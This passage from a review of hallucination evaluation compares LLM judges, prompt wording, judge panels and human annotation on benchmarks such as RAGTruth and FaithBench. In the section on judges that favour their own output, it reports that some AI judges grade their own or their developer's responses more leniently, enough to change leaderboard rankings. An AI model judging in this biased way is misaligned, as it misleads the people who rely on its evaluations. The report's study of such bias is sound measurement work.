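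Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the cause. One plausible explanation is that the models differ in how literally they apply the definition. Because the references are so short, a literal reading of the faithfulness prompt would flag nearly every answer, as the strict entailment model did. GPT-5.4 may therefore have followed the instructions closely, while Claude Opus 4.7 replaced them with a more lenient rule that happened to match the annotator's. If so, Claude Opus 4.7 would be the worse choice for measuring strict faithfulness.

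The factual prompt brought the two models' rates much closer together, to 47.8% and 44.1%. The four OpenAI and Anthropic judges also agreed well under that prompt, with kappas between 0.72 and 0.88.

The judge's capability did affect how well it applied the factual criterion. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 12% of the hallucinations in the 900 answers, while Llama-3-8B missed 65%. The factual prompt is harder to apply because the judge has to recognize false details that the reference doesn't mention. For example, a judge that lacks the correct publication date for a novel may accept a wrong one.

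Simple tests of the prompt before the main experiment didn't reveal this weakness. Each judge labelled six cases, including a correct answer with a true addition and one with a false addition. All seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, got all six right. A judge that understands a rule well enough to label a few clear examples may still apply it poorly to real answers.

### How far the results extend

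The false alarms in this experiment are errors only by the standard of factual correctness. Nobody labelled the 900 answers for faithfulness, so the data can't show which judge applied the faithfulness prompt most accurately.

The effect of the criterion is probably unusually large here because the references are very short. A full document supports many more of the claims in a summary than the word "Melbourne" supports in an answer about a river. The answering models were also small and often wrong. A stronger model would make fewer false claims and might add more true details, so a faithfulness prompt might overstate its factual error rate by a larger proportion. Valjakka and colleagues did not test this.

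The human labels also have limits, since all the comparisons use one main annotator's labels. That annotator's kappa with a second annotator was 0.81, compared with 0.60 to 0.78 for the OpenAI and Anthropic judges when they used the factual prompt. Valjakka and colleagues didn't record how often the annotators looked beyond the reference, so it is unclear how many labels depended on a web search.

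Agreement was also lower on unfinished answers. The length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, most of them responses to TruthfulQA questions. GPT-5.4's kappa with the factual prompt was 0.79 on complete answers and 0.56 on unfinished ones. The two human annotators also agreed less on unfinished answers, but the difference was smaller (0.83 and 0.75). For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, the criterion had an effect on both complete and unfinished answers.

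### Asking the same question in different words

Testers also reword prompts without meaning to change the criterion. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) tested how often this changes a judge's verdict. In the part most relevant to hallucination, 25 judges decided whether 250 statements based on TruthfulQA were factually correct. Each judge saw every statement with two of five prompt wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only" and "Fact-check the statement below. Reply YES (correct) or NO (incorrect)".

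A judge may also change its verdict when given an identical prompt twice, so Bellibatlu repeated one wording unchanged and subtracted that variation. The average covers 24 judges and excludes one that was too inconsistent on identical prompts. On average, a judge gave the same verdict about 97% of the time when the prompt was identical and 91% when the wording changed, so rewording reduced agreement by 5.7 percentage points. The reduction ranged from about 1 point for the most stable judges to 14 points for Mistral's Magistral Small.

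Changed verdicts affect a hallucination rate only if they don't cancel out. Bellibatlu measured consistency, not rates, so the results don't show how many changes cancelled out. For GPT-5-mini in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, the changes from lengthening the factual prompt nearly cancelled out, while almost all the changes from switching the criterion went in the same direction.

Rewording had a larger effect when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, lowering agreement by 18.1 points. Much of this came from the scale, since a judge can easily move from a 3 to a 4. When Bellibatlu grouped the ratings into high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points. A hallucination test that asks for a severity rating instead of a yes or no would probably be sensitive to rewording for the same reason. However, a yes-or-no test may only look more stable, because it hides changes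 in the judge's confidence that are too small to reverse the verdict.

Larger judges weren't consistently more stable. Among three Qwen3 models, rewording the factual question reduced stability by 6.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 4.2 for the 14-billion and 4.4 for the 32-billion. Stability also depended on how the judge was run. When the factual question was repeated unchanged, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same verdict every time through a direct connection, but only 91% of the time through agent software that sent items in batches of fifty.

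Bellibatlu points out that consistency isn't accuracy. A judge that makes the same mistake with every wording would get a perfect score for consistency. The study also assumes that its wordings mean the same thing, which no independent reader confirmed. It includes no OpenAI models.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) offers a little evidence on OpenAI models, though for a different task. Two judges each compared pairs of responses to ten questions, using two prompts that were meant to be equivalent. GPT-4o-mini chose the same response under both prompts for eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for seven. Ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate, and the prompts differed in more than wording because one also included step-by-step instructions.

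### When "yes" changes its meaning

Rewording a question can also reverse what the answers mean. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* included a prompt that asked whether a response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant the response was wrong, whereas in the other prompts "yes" meant it was correct. The scoring compared the words without accounting for the reversal, so a judge that answered both questions correctly appeared to contradict itself.

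The mistake made every judge look inconsistent by almost the same amount. Bellibatlu took this as a sign that the benchmark was at fault, since real sensitivity to wording should vary between models. Bellibatlu has withdrawn the original figures, and the current version excludes reversed questions, so neither set of results shows whether judges struggle with them.

This kind of error could distort a hallucination rate much more than ordinary inconsistency would. Suppose a judge correctly finds that 10% of answers contain errors. If the tester changes the question from "Is this correct?" to "Does this contain errors?" but keeps counting "no" as a hallucination, the reported rate will be 90%. Testers can prevent this by converting every verdict to a label such as "hallucinated" or "sound" before counting.

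### Revising a prompt to match human labels

Testers can also revise a judge's prompt until its labels match people's. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM* to evaluate a system that reads a language model's internal activity and lists the instructions the model has received. They counted a listed instruction as a hallucination if nothing in the prompt, the context or the model's response supported it.

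Two annotators had to revise their rubric first, then labelled 113 listed instructions from 18 reports and settled their disagreements. The LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, labelled the same items, but its agreement with the annotators was a kappa of 0.441, below the minimum of 0.70 that Gressel and colleagues had set. The team then revised the judge's prompt to penalize unsupported goals, prohibitions, changes of scope and added conditions more explicitly, and kappa rose to 0.705.

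This revision made the judge's instructions stricter about additions, whereas the factual prompt used by Valjakka and colleagues made them more lenient. Both changes brought the judge closer to the human labels because the humans in the two studies applied different criteria. No single level of strictness is correct in general, so a tester cannot copy it from one study to another.

The improvement may also be smaller on new material. Gressel and colleagues tested the revised prompt on the same 113 items that had exposed the first prompt's weaknesses, a practice Arawjo warns against. The final kappa was just above their minimum, and with so few items, a few different labels could have put it below.

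## Experiments that change only the judge

Judges can disagree widely even when they follow the same instructions. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), five LLM judges used the same prompt to check the same responses from an AI coach for dental hygiene students. The hallucination rates they reported ranged from 3.5% to 39%.

### Five judges and a dental coach

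The coach reads a clinical scenario and a student's reply, then writes feedback. DeShong and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, as coaches and had each respond to 200 scenarios. Three of the judges were open models and two were commercial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The judges' prompt defined a hallucination as a claim presented as fact that is invented or that the scenario doesn't support. It exempted general clinical knowledge and reasonable recommendations.

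| Judge | Qwen coach | Granite coach | Gap in points (95% interval) | Flags no other judge shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.0 (−3.0 to 5.0) | 3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14.0% | 11.5% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.0% | 15.5% | 3.5 (−4.0 to 11.0) | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.0% | 17.0% | 3.0 (−4.5 to 10.5) | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 21.5% | 17.5 (9.0 to 26.5) | 39 |

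All five judges flagged the Qwen coach more often than the Granite coach, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's gap had an interval that excluded zero. A tester who used GPT-6.1 Sol would therefore report that the Granite coach hallucinates much less, while one who used any of the other four would report no detectable difference.

The agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five judges read the same 400 responses. If the Qwen coach happened to do unusually badly on these scenarios, every judge would see it. But the judges also agreed on direction when the coaches were trained on fewer than the original 3,800 examples. All five flagged the Granite coach more often with 1,000 examples and the Qwen coach more often with 2,000.

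The judges disagreed on whether extra training helped the Granite coach. When the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,800 examples, the coach's hallucination rate rose from 12.0% to 21.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol as judge and from 8.5% to 15.5% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Qwen3.8-27B's figure stayed at 17.0%, and the other two judges' figures fell slightly. Although GPT-6.1 Sol was the strictest judge in the table, it gave the 2,000-example version a lower rate than Qwen3.8-27B did, so subtracting a fixed amount from its rates wouldn't make them match Qwen3.8-27B's.

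Some of the disagreement came from cases that the prompt didn't cover. The Qwen coaches trained on 2,000 and 3,800 examples produced 35 responses that reached the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or invented text. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 18 of them as hallucinated and Granite-4.2-30B flagged two. These responses don't explain GPT-6.1 Sol's large gap, which was still 16.1 points without them.

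### What a lone flag means

DeShong and colleagues call a flag that none of the other four judges shares a "lone flag". GPT-6.1 Sol raised 121 flags, and 39 of them were lone flags, 29 on the Qwen coach and 10 on the Granite coach. Without those 39, the gap it measured between the two coaches would fall by more than half, from 17.5 points to 8.

Lone flags don't show which judge is right. GPT-6.1 Sol may have been too strict, or it may have caught real hallucinations that the others missed. Judges have made both kinds of mistake before. GPT-6 Sol, an earlier model in the same line, flagged too many RAGTruth responses, and one candidate judge for FACTS Grounding missed most of the ungrounded answers. If the other judges on a panel were that lenient, most of a better judge's correct flags would be lone flags.

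The number of lone flags from GPT-6.1 Sol also depends on the other judges on the panel. Granite-4.2-30B rarely flagged anything, and it did not flag 79 responses that at least two other judges had flagged. Replacing it with a stricter judge would probably lower that number, even though GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts would stay the same. DeShong and colleagues plan to have dental hygiene experts review the lone flags, but no expert has yet graded any of the responses.

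### Earlier detectors and newer judges

Disagreement was worse among older automatic methods. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared word-overlap scores, similarity scores, trained classifiers and GPT-4 on dialogue and question-answering data. Most pairs of methods correlated weakly or not at all. A classifier called Critic scored 0.83 for agreement with human labels on one set of dialogues but 0.49 on another, where guessing would score at least 0.50. GPT-4 was more consistent, scoring between 0.66 and 0.84.

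Even when the older methods agreed, their agreement could be misleading. On two sets of dialogues, two of the methods were both right about more than 80% of the responses, because they flagged every response as hallucinated and most of them were.

The choice of method also affected whether larger models seemed to hallucinate less. Kulkarni and colleagues tested 37 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. Larger models did better when GPT-4 was the judge, but sometimes did worse when scored on similarity to the source. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor similarity scores but good scores from GPT-4.

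Godbole and Jia found that evaluators of similar overall quality could err in opposite directions. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three trained detectors on summaries of media interviews, and all five had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the best summarizer's error rate by 12.3 points, while one detector overestimated it by 11.2. When they counted whole summaries instead of sentences, these errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points. On another dataset, RAGTruth, the evaluators consistently overestimated error rates, so a tester couldn't have used one dataset to predict the direction of the error on the other.

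Newer LLM judges agree better in some settings. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the OpenAI and Anthropic judges agreed with one another at kappas of 0.72 to 0.88 under the factual prompt, which included reference answers. In the dental study, the judges had no reference answer for the hallucination question. Those judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave the same label to 80.5% of the responses, which works out to a kappa of only about 0.47.

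Judges can also disagree when they have the same evidence. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), a Llama model and a Qwen model checked the same extracted claims against the same retrieved passages, but their labels for Mistral 7B's responses matched only 71.9% of the time. On a separate set of short questions, each judge excluded answers that it considered abstentions or couldn't verify, so changing the judge also changed the denominator of the hallucination rate.

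Newer judges with similar balanced accuracy can still err in opposite directions, as Perplexity Decider and GPT-6 Sol did on RAGTruth.

### When rankings hold and when they flip

Changing the judge usually affects a model's rate more than its rank, because a strict judge tends to be strict with every model. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which studied an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, had three judges score seven models. One judge gave consistently higher scores and another gave consistently lower ones, but the rank correlations between judges were 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), which tested whether models stay consistent in long conversations, three judges ranked the models identically on 200 outputs.

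Models with nearly equal rates can easily swap places in rank when the judge changes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) used three judges to count hallucinated responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked first under two judges and second under the third, with 31 hallucinated responses to o3-mini-high's 29. Reversing the verdict on two responses would have produced a tie.

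Godbole and Jia checked whether evaluators' scores showed the same statistically significant differences between models as human labels did. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was wrong on 20% of model pairs and GPT-4 Turbo on 26%, either showing a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missing one. No evaluator rated a model significantly better when people had rated it significantly worse, but each dataset had at most six models, many of them similar in quality, so there were few clear differences to reverse.

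The more a judge's errors differ between two models, the larger the gap in hallucination rates they can reverse. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models but only 0.8 points for large ones. If the same bias applied to a direct comparison, a small model could hallucinate six points less often than a large one and still rank below it. Godbole and Jia also found that evaluators often rejected accurate claims that paraphrased the source and accepted false ones that reused its wording. A model that paraphrases heavily could therefore rank below one that copies, even if it hallucinates less.

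A three-point gap could also reverse by chance on a new set of 200 scenarios, even with the same judge, because the intervals for the dental coaches extend 4 to 9 points on either side of the measured gap.

Outside hallucination testing, a judge can reverse even clear differences between models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare pairs of chatbot responses that people had already voted on. The responses came from nine models, which gave 36 pairs of models to order. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered only two pairs differently from the voters, while GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, ordered 15 differently. The voters had a clear preference in 23 pairs. GPT-6 Luna's judgments showed a significant winner in 14 of those, and in seven of the 14 the winner was the model the voters liked less.

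More verdicts from the same judge wouldn't have fixed these errors. On 16 of the 23 clear pairs, GPT-6 Luna did not reliably match the voters' preference at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor performance. They were also measuring people's preferences between responses, which leave more room for disagreement than facts do.

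The type of question probably matters more than the number of judges. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that replacement judges agreed with the original on 97% and 98% of 100 answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test with definite correct answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that on Arena-Hard, a test of general response quality, judges from different companies disagreed about which model ranked higher in roughly 18% to 29% of model pairs, though cut-off answers may have affected this result. Hallucination tests fall between these two. Checking a short answer against a reliable reference is similar to grading an exam question, while checking a page of clinical advice without a reference requires far more judgment.

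Changing the judge can affect some rankings more than others, even within one benchmark. When *Omni-Persona* (2026), a paper on personalized assistants, replaced its judge, the rank correlation was 0.91 for one accuracy measure and 0.66 for another. Testers who report that a ranking changed little under a new judge should therefore say which ranking they checked.

### Judges that favour their own output

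Leaderboards often use a judge that is also one of the models being ranked, or that comes from the same company as one. Any bias towards its own output is hard to measure, because that output may deserve its high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for confusing bias with quality, and instead compares the judge's scores with more reliable judgments of the same responses.

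Jacovi and colleagues found that the three judges in the original FACTS Grounding test rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. This may overstate the bias, since some of the difference could reflect the quality of the outputs. The researchers averaged the three judges' scores, so if only one judge favours a model, about a third of the advantage remains, while models from companies with no judge on the panel get no such benefit.

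DeShong and colleagues used a neutral judge, Gemma-4-31B, as a control. If Qwen3.8-27B favoured the Qwen coach, it should have flagged that coach less, relative to the Granite coach, than Gemma did. Instead, it flagged the Qwen coach relatively more, by half a point. The test wasn't very sensitive, though, because the interval included up to 6.5 points of favouritism. Granite-4.2-30B showed no detectable favouritism towards the Granite coach either.

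Other tests that compare answers with a text also suggest that the effect is small. Gemini was itself the judge in the retrieval leaderboard where Gemini 2.0 Flash came second by two responses. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found few answers that were accepted by the model that wrote them but rejected by every other judge. However, a single other lenient judge is enough to keep a case from being counted. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, GPT-5.4 ranked itself first, but its scores for itself differed from the other judges' scores no more than its scores for its rivals did. With only seven models, the test could neither confirm nor rule out a bias.

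Self-preference is clearer when judges assess overall quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, 11 judges graded 11 models. After adjusting for how good each model was and how lenient each judge was, the average model gained 2.6 points from grading itself, and the weakest gained 12.9.

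These biases can determine which model ranks first. On *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on requests from scientists, GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest of three judges but graded its own responses much less strictly. The advantage this gave it was about twice the gap between first and second place on the leaderboard. Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

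Not every judge favours models from its own company. Han and Kim found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models more than human voters did, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them lower than voters did. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's models but strongly favoured Anthropic's. *Play Favorites* (2025) likewise found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. Choosing a judge from another company therefore removes one known source of bias, but that judge may still favour some models over others.

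### Whether panels help

A panel can dilute one judge's bias, but the rule for combining the judges' verdicts affects the hallucination rate. In the dental results, the published counts imply that 159 of the 400 responses were flagged by at least one judge and 92 by at least two. The rate is therefore 40% if one flag is enough and 23% if two are necessary.

Panels improve accuracy most when their members make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges carries as much information as

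*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

Choosing judges from different companies barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

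Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the main set of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Han and Kim's panel of five also did worse than its two best members at matching the human ranking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no panel that clearly beat the best single judge at grading answers against a list of criteria.

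Those comparisons are somewhat unfair to panels, because a tester can't identify the best judge without human labels. The average member of Kohli's panel was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random. A panel is the safer choice for a tester with no labels, but a tester who can get some will often do better by using them to find a good judge than by adding more judges.

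Giving the judges a reliable reference can help far more than either. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true statements from a fact-checking dataset and made false versions by changing a number. Working from memory, a majority of three small judges accepted 43% of the false statements and only 58% of the true ones. When the same judges saw the evidence behind each statement, they judged every statement correctly. This was an easy test, since the evidence directly contradicted the changed number.

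The three judges unanimously accepted 10 of 190 false scientific claims without a reference, and none when they could read the relevant abstract. A panel of larger models, also without references, unanimously accepted 21.

Testers who send only disputed cases to a human or a more careful check will miss the mistakes that all the judges make together. In the test with changed numbers, all three judges accepted the same 20% of the false statements, and checking only the disagreements would have caught none of these errors. The sample that people review therefore needs to include answers on which the judges agree.

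## How far human labels can be trusted

Testers use human labels to choose judges, measure the judges' errors and correct reported hallucination rates. But annotators disagree and overlook hallucinations. When researchers re-annotated RAGTruth's test set with help from a language model, the share of responses labelled as hallucinated rose from about 35% to about 59%.

### Agreement on hard cases

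Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, asked people to label summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. They took ten models' summaries of the same passages from Vectara's leaderboard. Some of the passages were traps, such as those that combined facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Bao and colleagues ran three trained detectors and two GPT judges on the summaries, and kept 115 passages for which these five detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries.

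In a pilot with 30 summaries, the annotators didn't know the European sports terms in some passages, and other passages contradicted themselves. The researchers removed these passages, along with those that contained stray captions or advertisements, which left 75 passages and 750 summaries.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect span and gave it one of three labels:

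- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that contradicts the passage, or that neither the passage nor general knowledge supports.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination, but one that general knowledge or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- **Questionable:** a borderline case that different people might classify differently.

A summary with no marked spans counted as consistent. Any other summary received the worst label among its spans. The labels, from worst to best, were unwanted, questionable and benign.

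Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.749 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.679 with benign as a third category, and to 0.582 with questionable as the third category and benign counted as consistent. The researchers give no separate figures for benign and questionable but describe agreement on both as low. In the preprint of *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the same 0.679 for a two-way split between unwanted summaries and those labelled consistent or benign, so it is unclear how the benign label alone affects agreement.

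The annotators reached this level of agreement only after discussing their differences. When they first worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero. It rose considerably after the discussion, in which they were encouraged to keep any label they were confident about. Some of the rise probably came from annotators noticing errors they had missed, and some may have come from persuasion.

The disputed labels have a large effect on hallucination rates, as four of the ten models show.

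| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted and questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Command-R | 68% | 84% | 92% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third among the ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but ranks seventh if all three labels count. For 16 of its 75 summaries, the worst label was benign. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary material, since the researchers chose the passages for their difficulty.

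### Why agreement varies between studies

Annotators agreed more often on RAGTruth, where two people labelled each response independently. Niu and colleagues report agreement on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans, but these figures include agreement by chance. If both annotators flagged 43% of the responses, the share that RAGTruth finally labelled as hallucinated, they would have agreed on 51% by chance, and their kappa would be about 0.83. On the Arabic HalluScore data that Alansari and colleagues used, kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98.

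These differences more likely come from the material than from the annotators' expertise. RAGTruth includes every response the six models gave, and many of them are plainly right or wrong. FaithBench consists mostly of summaries on which detectors had already disagreed, and people may find many of the same cases difficult. Expertise doesn't explain the differences, since many of FaithBench's annotators had published research on hallucination, while RAGTruth's came from a commercial vendor and had degrees in subjects such as English and communications.

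How often annotators agree also depends on whether they label whole responses or spans. Two annotators can agree that a response contains a hallucination even if they have different sentences in mind, but to agree on a span they must mark the same words. This is probably why agreement on RAGTruth is 13 points lower for spans than for responses.

Annotation guidelines differ in how much they leave to opinion. The HalluScore annotators had a fixed rule for answers that expressed doubt. The FaithBench annotators had to decide whether a reader would welcome an addition, and that decision depends on the reader they imagined.

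Revising the guidelines can raise agreement substantially. In *PRISM*, the kappa between two annotators rose from 0.532 to 0.746 after Gressel and colleagues revised the rubric. Practice may account for some of the increase, which is about as large as the difference in agreement between FaithBench's easiest and hardest label distinctions.

Annotators can agree more often without their labels getting closer to what the tester wants to measure. If they followed a rule to flag every sentence not copied from the source, they would agree almost perfectly, but the resulting hallucination rate would be useless. Annotators also agree when they overlook the same error, so high agreement doesn't show that they were thorough.

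### One label for a whole summary

By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* examines whether annotators follow this rule when they give a long text only one label. Suppose one sentence in a three-sentence summary is unsupported. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, the minimum score is 0 and the average is 0.67. An annotator who applies the rule will call the summary unfaithful, but one who goes by a general impression may call it faithful.

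The researchers tested this on four benchmarks that have one label per summary. Five open models labelled each sentence, and the researchers compared the benchmark's labels with the minimum and the average of those sentence labels. If the annotators were strict and the models made no mistakes, the minimum would match the annotators' labels perfectly. For summaries of *M* sentences, each faithful with probability *p* independently of the others, the squared correlation between the average and the annotators' labels would be

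*M p*ᴹ⁻¹ / (1 + *p* + … + *p*ᴹ⁻¹).

With three sentences and a *p* of 0.9, the minimum and the average have a correlation of 0.95, so they would be hard to tell apart even under ideal conditions. Model mistakes also distort the minimum more, because one false alarm changes it from 1 to 0. The researchers therefore calculated how many mistakes the test could tolerate. On AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news summaries, the limit was 17.5% of sentences. They then labelled 492 sentences by hand across the four benchmarks and found that all five models made fewer mistakes than the limits allowed.

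The average matched the benchmark's labels better for all five models on HaluEval and AggreFact-Other, and for three of the five on the other two benchmarks, AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. *Averaging Bias* concludes that annotators tend to accept a summary when most of it is right.

This conclusion is weaker than the results suggest, because HaluEval's labels don't come from annotators and so can't show how annotators read. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) lists HaluEval among the benchmarks without human-verified labels, since its developers prompted a model to write hallucinations on purpose.

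AggreFact-Other has a different problem because it includes answers and isolated claims that the software often split into fragments. The person checking a sample of these "sentences" could not judge 54% of them. For all five models, a deliberately lenient rule, which passes a summary if even one sentence is faithful, also matched the human labels better than the strict rule did. No sensible annotator would use that rule, so false alarms on fragments probably explain at least part of its closer match.

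The small differences on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm don't show that annotators were strict, either. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the correlation was only 0.03 higher for the average than for the minimum, even when 60% of the labels came from an averaging rule.

A manual review provides more direct evidence. The researchers looked for summaries that their benchmark labelled faithful even though all five models had flagged a sentence. On the three benchmarks other than HaluEval, they reviewed 51 such sentences and confirmed that 37 were unfaithful. These summaries made up 40% of those labelled faithful on AggreFact-Other, but only 7% on DiverSumm and 2% on AggreFact-CNN. The review shows that some summaries labelled faithful as a whole contain errors, but it doesn't establish how many, because these shares exclude errors that any of the five models missed.

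Annotators can also miss errors within a sentence. In one meeting summary, they accepted a sentence that reported unanimous support for a resolution, but the transcript recorded only that "the ayes have it", which means a majority. The researchers reviewed 20 accepted sentences in which all five models had flagged an unsupported detail, and confirmed the error in nine.

### Labelling sentence by sentence

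One solution is to have people label each sentence, then compute the answer's label using the strict rule. Chen and colleagues did this for TRIVIA+, a benchmark of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied documents. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary, and each answer received the strictest label among its sentences. A single contradicted or not-mentioned sentence makes an answer unfaithful, while supplementary sentences count as faithful.

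Two carefully annotated benchmarks can measure different things, as the "supplementary" label in TRIVIA+ shows. The TRIVIA+ labels closely follow the definition in Google's FACTS Grounding test, which exempts claims that don't need grounding, so "supplementary" probably covers sentences that make such claims. RAGTruth's annotators had stricter instructions and might have flagged some of the same sentences.

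Labeling was also difficult because the documents were long, averaging 9,300 characters with a maximum of 94,000. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was correct about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were correct about 89% of the time.

Chen and colleagues therefore collected more votes. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers then used a statistical model to identify the least reliable annotators and removed them. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each sample in the rest of the data.

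Taking the strictest label causes false alarms to accumulate. If the final labels wrongly and independently flag 2% of sound sentences, an answer with ten sound sentences has an 18% chance of counting as hallucinated. Sentence-level labelling therefore reduces the risk of missing an error in a long answer but increases the risk of rejecting a sound one. Chen and colleagues plan to publish the sentence labels, which would let other testers apply a different rule.

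### What a second review finds

Two teams have re-annotated parts of RAGTruth, and both found many more hallucinations. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision called RAGTruth++. Two annotators independently reviewed 408 responses that answered questions or summarized news, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865, or from about 0.2 to 2.1 per response.

Yu and colleagues then produced their own revision, RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers the whole test set of 2,675 responses. A language model checked every response and flagged 1,546 (58%) where its judgment differed from the original annotation. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each flagged response and resolved their differences through discussion. RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses as the original and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans. The original had 943 hallucinated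 responses, so the new total should be about 1,580.

Some of the added spans are clear mistakes that the original annotators missed. One article reported that 100 people on a ship had fallen ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model's summary gave 100 passengers and 5 crew. Another source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe", and the model changed this to the more familiar "John Doe".

Other additions depend on how strictly the annotator reads. Of the 3,540 new spans, 39% are unsupported generalizations and 18% are inferences stated as fact. For example, a source called Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria, and the model called it a "common route". Many readers would accept that paraphrase. About a quarter of the new spans involve errors in numbers or logic, which are less debatable. The original annotators seem to have missed many real errors, but the reviewers may also have applied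 a stricter standard.

The choice between the two sets of labels can determine whether a judge appears to flag too many responses or too few, and therefore whether a tester would correct its rate down or up. In the tests by Liu, Xue and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol's error rates implied that it would flag 52% of what appear to be the same 2,675 responses. That is 17 points too many by the original labels and about 7 points too few by the revised ones.

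Seo and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction when they reviewed 1,749 single statements from fact-checking benchmarks. They judged 117 labels (6.7%) to be wrong, in addition to the 9.1% of items that were ambiguous. The published totals imply that well over half of the 117 corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". The sample included 100 items from RAGTruth, 50 of which were labeled "supported" both before and after the review.

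The difference in tasks is one plausible explanation. An annotator reading a long response for errors can easily miss one, so a second review finds more hallucinations. An annotator checking a single statement may instead miss the supporting passage in a long document, so a second review finds more support. The sample was also unusual, because Seo and colleagues had filtered out vague statements and balanced the number of supported and unsupported items. They warn against applying their 16% total for wrong and ambiguous labels to the original benchmarks.

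After the researchers cleaned up the labels, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine detectors, even though its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 improved more, from 72.7 to 85.4, and moved up to second. The detectors that changed places had all started within four points of one another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first, and the bottom of the ranking did not change either.

### Settling disputes between labels and models

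In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) reviewed two older sets of news summaries in which three experts had checked every summary. A summary in SummEval (1,600 summaries) counts as hallucinated unless all three experts gave it full marks for consistency. A summary in QAGS-C (235 summaries) counts as hallucinated if at least two experts rejected the same sentence.

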